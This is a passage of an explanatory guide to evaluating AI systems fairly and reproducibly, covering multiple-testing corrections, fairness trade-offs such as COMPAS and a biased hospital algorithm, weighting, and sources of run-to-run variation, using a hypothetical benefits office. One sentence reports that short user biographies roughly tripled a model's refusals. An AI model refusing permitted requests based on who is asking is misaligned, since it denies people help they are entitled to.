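If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0026, 0.004 and 0.03, the first two pass. The third exceeds 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028, so the office declares two gaps. Without the correction, it would declare at least four.

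The correction makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 900 cases per group without it and about 1,700 at a significance level of 0.0025, which is a good reason to keep the fixed list of groups short. The correction is unnecessary for some decisions. If the office will accept System A only when its performance is shown to be above a threshold in each language separately, testing three languages doesn't make a wrong acceptance more likely, because a system that falls short in one language would still have to pass that language's test by chance.

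Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a free toolbox for medical imaging that applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. They advise against testing every pair of groups, which would take 190 tests for 20 groups, and instead compare each group with the rest of the data. To get p-values, the toolbox shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large as the real one, after adjusting each gap for its noise. It uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and lets users set a minimum group size, though groups below the minimum should still appear in the report. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results.

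The toolbox defines the complement of women under 25 as people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. A gap between the two groups could then come from sex, age or the combination. An office that wants to know whether phone users writing in Vietnamese get worse answers than everyone else should compare them with all other users, including those who share one of the two traits.

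At 4.6 standard errors, the gap between English and Vietnamese would survive the Holm-Bonferroni correction even if the office had tested 2,000 groups.

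## Working out why groups differ

Chance can't explain the 32-point gap between English and Vietnamese, but the office can't tell from the gap's size what to fix. Vietnamese speakers may ask harder questions, the markers may have rejected more of the right answers given to them, or System A may handle Vietnamese badly. Harder questions would produce a gap even with an excellent assistant. A poor or unfair system can also score the same in every group, so equal scores don't show that a system is good or fair.

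### The same tool in two groups

System A's answers are either right or wrong, but a tool that flags people makes two kinds of error, which affect different people. Suppose a clinic screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease that affects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. In both groups, the tool flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

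| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Sick people flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 95 |
| **Share of flagged people who are sick** | **69%** | **32%** |

The last row, the *positive predictive value*, differs between the groups only because the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease, is different. The tool works identically in both. In the second group, healthy people outnumber sick people by 19 to 1, so the tenth of healthy people it wrongly flags outnumber the nine tenths of sick people it correctly flags.

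A similar difference lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, the system that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended about equally often in both groups. These findings are compatible, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows with a formula:

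$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

FPR is the false positive rate (one minus the specificity), $p$ is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so $p/(1-p)$ is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the PPV and sensitivity are the same for both groups, the FPR must be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

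Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a score has good *calibration* if, for example, about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. They proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

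If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate, $p$. If people with the outcome score $x$ on average and people without it score $y$, then $p = px + (1-p)y$. The same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy this equation for two different base rates only if $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows that under further assumptions about the scores, all the common error rates and predictive values must differ between groups when base rates do.

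Equal results on one measure do not show that a system is sound. A coin toss, for example, has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Calibration can also hide discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both. But if Black applicants mostly live where defaults are common, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those who would have repaid.

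### What the best possible model keeps equal

Some gaps between groups would remain even if a model were as good as its data allow. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which ones in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Their best possible model gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the information it receives. One version receives only inputs such as age and symptoms, and the other also receives the person's group.

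Groups can differ only in their inputs. For example, one group may be older, but people of the same age with the same symptoms face the same risk in both groups. The outcome may instead be more common in one group but look the same wherever it occurs, like the disease at the clinic. Or the relationship between inputs and outcome may differ, perhaps because the same disease causes different symptoms or because nobody recorded an exposure at work. The table shows which equalities the best possible model guarantees in each case.

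| How the groups differ | Same score means same risk, group unknown | Same score means same risk, group known | Equal sensitivity and specificity, group unknown | Equal sensitivity and specificity, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frequency of the outcome only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relationship between inputs and outcome | No | Yes | No | No |

The clinic's tool fits the second row. It doesn't use group membership, so it gives the same flag to people in the first group whose risk is 69% and people in the second whose risk is 32%. A model that uses group membership can estimate both risks correctly. But if the clinic treats only people whose risk is at least 50%, the more accurate estimates make the sensitivity unequal, because the clinic will treat 90% of the sick people in the first group and none in the second.

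Equal accuracy isn't guaranteed in any of these cases. Even the best possible model is right 99% of the time about people whose risk is 1% but only half the time about people whose risk is 50%, so it is less accurate for a group with more uncertain cases. Giving the model a group label makes little difference when the inputs already reveal the group, as the language of an enquiry does at the benefits office.

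The table assumes that the data represent the people the system will serve. Pfohl and colleagues also consider *selection bias*, where some people are more likely than others to appear in the data. If selection depends only on people's inputs or group, the best model that uses group membership still gives correct probabilities for everyone. If it depends only on the outcome, the probabilities are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in each group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

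One of their simulations had this last kind of bias. The data included 80% of the people without the outcome, but only 50% of the people with it in one group and 25% in the other. Among people in the data whose true risk is 20%, 14% have the outcome in the first group and 7% in the second, so the best possible model learns to give those scores. Both scores would look correct in a test on the same data. The evaluator can discover the error only by finding out how people came to be in the data.

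The simulations generally agreed with the theory. For each kind of difference, Pfohl and colleagues generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. Including each person's group as a model input improved predictions, except where only the other inputs differed between groups or where those inputs already revealed the group.

They also used census records from California to predict whether about 950,000 workers earned more than $50,000, and whether about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For insurance, using people's race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. For income, using race and ethnicity helped less, and differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps. So gaps between the same groups in similar data can need different explanations.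 The true causes of the gaps in the census data are unknown, so these results illustrate the method but don't confirm that its explanations are correct.

### Comparing groups on the same mix of cases

A *weighted comparison* asks how groups would compare if they had the same mix of cases. Suppose the office has marked 300 English, 300 Spanish and 400 Vietnamese enquiries, and System A's scores are still 92%, 82% and 60%. The office divides the enquiries by topic:

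| | Documents and deadlines | Eligibility | Actual score | English score with this language's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 228 of 240 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 92% | 92% |
| Spanish | 38 of 40 (95%) | 208 of 260 (80%) | 82% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 120 of 160 (75%) | 120 of 240 (50%) | 60% | 86% |

Eligibility makes up 60% of the Vietnamese enquiries but only 20% of the English ones. To match the Vietnamese mix, the office counts each English eligibility answer three times and each of the remaining English answers as half. The English result is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 95, or 86%. The mix of topics accounts for 6 points of the gap between English and Vietnamese, leaving 26. For Spanish, the mix accounts for the entire gap.

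The weighting reduces precision. The margin of error for English doubles from 3.1 to 6.2 points because only 60 eligibility answers now account for most of the total weight. With rarer cases, the weights can become extreme. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group with everyone in the data and weighting each case by the estimated probability that a case like it comes from that group. Because these weights are probabilities, they never exceed 1.

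*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a change in performance into three parts: more of the harder but familiar cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent before. The last part matters at the office if only Vietnamese speakers ask about, say, a particular refugee programme. Because there are no English answers to reweight, evaluators have to leave those questions out of the comparison and report the omission.

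The evaluator must also choose what to hold constant. At the clinic, the groups differ only in how common the disease is, so the evaluator should hold disease prevalence constant. If the clinic reweights the second group until 20% of it is sick, the positive predictive value rises to 69% and the gap disappears. If only the inputs differ, the evaluator should match the groups on inputs. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs, neither adjustment will generally remove the gap, even for the best possible model.

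A gap that disappears after weighting may still be harmful. Pfohl and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily bad model can pass the test, since it may fail on the same cases in every group. System A is weaker on eligibility than on other topics in all three languages, and Spanish speakers do worse than English speakers only because they ask about it far more often. Spanish speakers still get a wrong answer 18% of the time. The office learns from the comparison only that improving the eligibility answers, rather than the system's Spanish, would help them.

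### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

Weighting can't help if the data record the wrong outcome. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, along with their health records. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs, without using race, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

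The algorithm was badly biased against Black patients when judged by health, although it looked fair when judged by cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the programme selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted cost accurately but underestimated Black patients' needs, because they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust.

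To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

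The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost then removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients with the same score. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reports that the manufacturer, Optum, nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other data to select patients. Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

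The benefits office could make the same mistake by counting an enquiry as resolved whenever the applicant doesn't write again. If Vietnamese speakers give up sooner, System A will appear to serve them well.

### The dispute over equal error rates

People disagree about whether unequal error rates are acceptable, even when base rates explain them. One side focuses on the people who are misclassified. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. If the false positive rates are 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, and a high-risk rating adds ten months, then Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of two months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that such people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

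*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law review article, argues that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. It treats unequal error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof. For example, the data may be biased, or the algorithm may compound a past injustice.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that fairness depends on whether everyone faces the same standard, and that error rates are a poor guide to this. If police began arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, though nobody would be better off. The rate can also fall because predictions get worse. In the Broward data, the rate for Black defendants matched the rate for white defendants after the researchers discarded information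 about Black defendants, which reduced the area under the curve from 76% to 57%, barely better than guessing.

Forcing the rates to be equal can harm both groups. Suppose the best policy is to detain anyone whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The standard for white defendants would be too strict, and most of the harm from the lenient standard for Black defendants would fall on Black communities. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "levelling down" when a developer achieves equality by making results worse for the better-served group. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested this kind of trade-off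 on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient attribute. Penalising models for differences between groups worsened several measures of performance within nearly all groups.

These results are a strong argument against adjusting scores until the error rates match, but they give little reason to stop measuring those rates. The case for a single threshold assumes that errors harm everyone equally and that the risk estimates are right. COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for some of the same offences. If the recorded outcome is biased, good calibration is no more reassuring than it was for the hospital algorithm.

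Other remedies leave the scores alone. More accurate predictions can reduce errors in every group, and an organisation can change what happens to people after a flag. At the clinic, a second test for flagged people, as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors, would cut the false alarms in the second group from 95 to about 10. It would also miss four or five more of the 50 sick people, so whether to use it depends on how harmful the treatment is compared with a missed case.

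### Checks in order

The office should look for the cause of System A's Vietnamese gap in the following order, because a mistake in an early check can invalidate the later ones.

1. Check for noise. If the gap could easily be due to chance, the office should collect more cases before trying to explain it. The Vietnamese gap passes this check.
2. Check the labels. The office should label a sample twice and correct the scores for marking errors. It should also ask whether the recorded outcome is only a stand-in, and compare it with a more direct measure. This need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three outcomes in the hospital case.
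3. Check the mix of cases. The office should repeat the weighted comparison by topic, using the corrected marks. If most of the gap disappears, it should improve the answers on the hard topics, whoever asks about them.
4. Check the quality of the inputs. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, give systematically biased readings for some racial groups, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes, and even a perfect model would receive those readings. At the office, a caseworker could restore the missing accents in 100 Vietnamese messages and run both versions. If the accuracy rises, software that restores accents may be the cheapest repair.
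5. Check the model. The office should give System A the same questions in careful English and careful Vietnamese, then test the language detection and the search of the office's rules separately. If System A finds the right rule but still answers wrongly more often in Vietnamese, the fault probably lies in the language model, and the vendor will have to fix or replace it.

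## Running a test that others can repeat

To find the cause of the Vietnamese gap, the office has to run System A several times, for example on the same messages with and without accents. If something else changes between runs, the office may wrongly attribute an improvement to the accents. Many things can change while the model's name stays the same: the software around the model, the wording of the prompt, how long the model reasons, how many attempts it gets, random variation in its answers, the computer, the actual model used under that name, and the automatic judge.

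### The harness and the reasoning effort

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The harness can affect scores more than the difference between two generations of models does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for one model with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

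| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

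The harnesses differ in how much of the model's reasoning they keep between the many requests that make up a game. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote and lost the rest of its reasoning after each request. With the provider's harness, its hidden reasoning stayed available between requests, and the software condensed the conversation when it grew long, a step known as compaction. Astra could therefore build on its earlier work instead of redoing it.

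Using the provider's harness also made the test cheaper at every level of effort, so the higher scores didn't come from spending more. Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the provider's harness on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. With the standard harness, Astra's score varied by 45 points across the six effort levels, and low effort scored lower than no reasoning. With the provider's harness, the score varied by about 3 points, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. A tester who used only one harness would misjudge how much effort matters in the other. The 62.7% score and the 99.9% reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement differ in effort level as well as harness. At maximum effort, Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the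 provider's harness than with the standard one.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain reasoning and turn on compaction. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

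In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this took the provider's harness. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two Astra models now score too close to 100% with the provider's harness to tell apart, but with the standard harness the newer one scores 7.6 points higher and still has room to improve.

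ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The provider's harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

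The result from the provider's harness is generally more useful to a buyer if the product it would buy has the same features. Comparing developers on that result means comparing whole products, because each developer's software contributes to the score. The standard harness removes that contribution, but it also tests how well a model takes notes for itself, which some buyers will never need it to do. Neither result measures how System A performs in the benefits office's own software. If that software drops earlier messages, an applicant who follows up with "and for my husband?" will get a poor answer from any model.

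ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other planning software for individual games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It warns against comparing the result with the human results because the people in its tests had no such help.

Testers can't always see every setting that affects a score. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks on a computer's command line, each score is for a model paired with an agent program. Epoch AI points out that some of these programs adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't inspect or correct.

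### Wording and the number of attempts

Small changes to a prompt can alter a score even when the question stays the same. In the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, some of the short user biographies roughly tripled Claude Opus's refusals. The instructions the office puts before each enquiry could have effects of a similar size, so the office should test them as carefully as it tests the model.

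*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested both rewording and repetition. It gave 18 models 544 easy tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

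The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of task variants counted only if the model was consistently right on all of them across repeated runs. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they can do the tasks, but not every time.

The exam doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the variants also change other things and the strict score includes repeated runs. It also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. That selection makes sense for a test of weak spots. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception, which matters little to an assistant that reads only text.

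A system's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how they are scored. Suppose System A had a 60% chance of answering each Vietnamese enquiry correctly on every attempt. With four attempts at each, it would get at least one right for 97% of the enquiries (1 − 0.4⁴) and all four right for only 13% (0.6⁴). If it always answered the same 60% of enquiries correctly and always failed the rest, both figures would be 60%, the same as its single-attempt score. Comparing the three figures therefore shows how many of the failures are due to chance.

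An applicant gets one answer and usually can't tell whether a second would be better, so the office should report the average over single attempts. The stricter figure is also useful, because two neighbours who ask about the same deadline should get the same date.

### Identical requests with different answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

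A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

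Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model computes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can decide which one the model picks, and everything after it may change.

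Thinking Machines shows that a graphics chip repeating the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed, therefore isn't the main reason answers vary. After the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

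*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's responses can differ significantly when the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip changes. Models that reason at length are especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

Answers worded differently can still get the same mark, as with the two correct versions of Feynman's birthplace. But some tasks leave little room for harmless variation. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in prompts that explicitly marked most of them, and repeated each request two to five times. Every list contained the same items in only 28% of the combinations of model and prompt.

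Testers who run a model on their own machines can remove these differences. An office that uses a vendor's service usually can't, so it has to repeat the test and measure the differences. Making the output repeatable doesn't make the score more accurate. If a system always gives the same answer to a borderline question, that answer is right or wrong by chance, and repeating the test will produce the same result.

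### The computing environment

When a model writes and runs programs during a test, the computer's memory and processing power can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, but six allowances of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest limits.

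The extra resources reduced infrastructure failures and, beyond a certain point, made the test easier. The strictest setup stopped a program the moment it exceeded its recommended allowance, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that no longer failed this way still failed for other reasons. Raising the allowance further increased the score by almost 4 points, while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points. The score rose because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

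The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards until they know the setups match. Anthropic found the same pattern in several of its own models but hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

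A test's limits should generally match the conditions in which the system will be used. If programmers will run the model on ordinary laptops, a test with unlimited memory overstates the performance they will get. If the office's website stops waiting for System A's answer after 30 seconds, the test should use the same time limit.

### Models, judges and tests that change

Developers update and withdraw models, sometimes within weeks. Four of the eight models Sarkar tested were no longer available from the same service ten weeks later, so nobody can rerun the study as designed.

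A model that is still available may not behave as it did when it was first tested. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to repeat three benchmarks of mental-health support in which one language model judges another's responses. On one benchmark, most scores came within 0.05 of the originals. On another, the results with the original GPT-4o judge and the original models were nearly identical, but some scores for newer or substituted versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models differed by more than 1.0. The researchers infer that the versions now available probably behave differently from those in the original study, but they could no longer run the originals for a side-by-side comparison.

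The third benchmark gives clearer evidence about judges. Its original judge models were no longer available, so Sprigler and colleagues had newer models score the same responses. On nearly every measure, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo had, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores than Gemini Pro had. The drops were largest for qualities such as empathy and active listening, and smaller for safety. A clinic that switched from the old judge to the new one between yearly tests would think its chatbot had become less empathetic, even if the chatbot's responses were the same.

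If the office must replace its judge, it should have the new judge re-mark the old answers. It should also collect new human marks to correct the new judge, or at least compare the new judge's marks with the existing human marks.

How researchers access a model can also affect its results. In *SlopBench*, a test of repetitive writing, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) accessed six of their 18 models, including those that ranked first and last, through resellers. Resellers may run a compressed version of a model or use different default settings and instructions. The researchers didn't check for such differences, so part of the gap between first and last place could come from the resellers.

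A test can change but keep the same name. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and published a corrected version, 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed almost the same. Either version can be used to rank agents, but scores from different versions aren't comparable.

### Questions and runs

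The average score depends on which questions the tester drew, on luck in each answer, and on anything that affects a whole run, such as a busy server. If a tester puts the same $n$ questions to a system in $K$ separate runs, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nK} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the long-run success rates of individual questions, $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of shifts that raise or lower the score of a whole run. With one run and no such shifts, the formula reduces to the usual $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The usual margin therefore accounts for chance variation in individual answers, but not for shifts that affect a whole run.

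Suppose the office tests 400 Vietnamese enquiries. System A always gets 40% of them right, always gets 20% wrong and has an even chance on the other 40%, which makes 60% on average. Then $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, and $\sigma_q^2$ is 0.24 − 0.10, or 0.14. If nothing shifts whole runs, the margins are as follows:

| Design | Answers to mark | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 enquiries, one run | 400 | ±4.8 |
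| 400 enquiries, two runs | 800 | ±4.3 |
| 800 enquiries, one run | 800 | ±3.4 |
| 400 enquiries, five runs | 2,000 | ±3.9 |
| 400 enquiries, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±3.7 |

For the same amount of marking, adding new questions reduces the margin of error more than repeating existing ones, and no number of repeats can make up for a small set of questions. Repeats are worthwhile when more questions are hard to find, when an automatic judge makes marking easy, or when the office wants to know how consistent the answers are.

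To find the standard error, the office should average the five marks for each enquiry, take the standard deviation of the 400 averages and divide it by √400. A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 answers from the five runs as independent cases, which would give a margin of 2.1 points, about half the correct one.

That calculation leaves out shifts between runs, which the office can estimate from the five totals. Random variation in individual answers should give the totals a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (√(0.10/400)). If their actual standard deviation is 2.5, shifts of about 2 points are probably adding to it, though five runs give only a rough estimate. With these shifts, the margin is 6.2 points for one run and 4.3 for five. Testing more enquiries in the same run wouldn't reduce the error from these shifts. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates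 vary with the time of day, and recommends running tests at several times and on several days.

### Comparing two systems question by question

If two systems answer the same questions, the tester should compare them on each question before averaging. Hard questions lower both scores, and a comparison question by question cancels much of that shared variation. Suppose the office gives Systems A and B the same 300 English enquiries:

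| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System A right** | 264 | 12 |
| **System A wrong** | 3 | 21 |

System A gets 92% right and System B 89%. If the office treated these as results from two separate samples, the lead would be 3 points, give or take 4.7, which could easily be due to chance. But the systems differ on only 15 enquiries, and System A wins 12 of those. The standard error of the difference is

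$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the share of questions that only System A gets right and $c$ is the share that only System B gets right. Here they are 4% and 1%, so the margin is 2.5 points and the lead is unlikely to be chance. With several runs, the office would subtract the two systems' average marks on each enquiry and use the standard deviation of those 300 differences. It should also alternate the systems within each session, so that a slow afternoon affects both.

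When systems are tested on different questions, the questions alone can create a gap between their scores. In Sarkar's table, one MiniMax model has a consistency score of 0.96 and another has 0.70, where 1 means identical lists every time. The first score comes from three prompts and the second from six. Only two prompts appear in both sets, and both models scored 1 on those. By contrast, two gpt-oss models completed 18 of the same prompts, and on those the larger model was clearly less consistent, scoring 0.39 to the smaller one's 0.77.

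A tester comparing more than two systems can check how stable their ranking is. Sarkar repeatedly drew a random sample of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, then scored every model on that sample and ranked them again. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. Someone choosing from this table could safely rule out the last model but would have little basis for preferring the first to the second.

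### The run record

A written description of a test is rarely enough to repeat it, so testers need to save exactly what they ran. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) tried to reproduce a 2023 system that distinguishes AI-written text from human writing. The original paper reported a score of 0.740 out of 1 on one English test, but they got 0.603 with the released code and 0.810 with their own reconstruction. The original paper described splitting the data randomly, but the released code split it by topic and lacked the paper's rule for when to stop training. The released code may not have been the version that produced the published score.

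The office can copy this record and replace the invented entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and route | `system-a-2026-11-30`, through the vendor's own service |
| Dates and times | 18 to 22 January 2027, one run a day, at a different hour each day |
| Test set | 1,000 enquiries, version 2, with a copy of the file |
| Harness | Version 1.4, with a copy of the code; keeps earlier messages in a conversation |
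| Prompts | Full text of the instructions, and one complete request exactly as sent |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 0.7, no fixed random seed, search of the office's rules switched on |
| Limits | 30 seconds and 2,000 tokens per answer; memory and processor allowance for any programs the system runs |
| Attempts | Five per enquiry, all counted |
| Failures | 31 timeouts in 5,000 requests; 22 succeeded on one retry, and 9 counted as wrong |
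| Judge | Exact model, date, settings and marking instructions, and which answers people marked |
| Raw outputs | All 5,000 answers, each with its enquiry number, run, time and mark |

Some details of a test cannot be recovered later. Roongta and colleagues released all 19,928 of their models' outputs, so anyone can score them again. But the release has no overall record of dates, temperatures or random seeds, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can regenerate the sample exactly. If the vendor doesn't reveal an exact model version, the office should record that too. It can also put the same 50 enquiries to System A every week, since a sudden change in the answers may be the only sign the office gets of an update.

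Failures need their own entry because their causes are easy to misidentify. One DeepSeek model never returned a usable result in Sarkar's study. Sarkar first concluded that the model was inaccessible, then found that the test software's time limit was the most likely explanation. By then the service had withdrawn the model, so Sarkar couldn't confirm this. The benefits office should report the number of failures separately for each language. If Vietnamese answers take more tokens than English ones, a 2,000-token limit could cut off more of them and create part of the gap the office is trying to explain.

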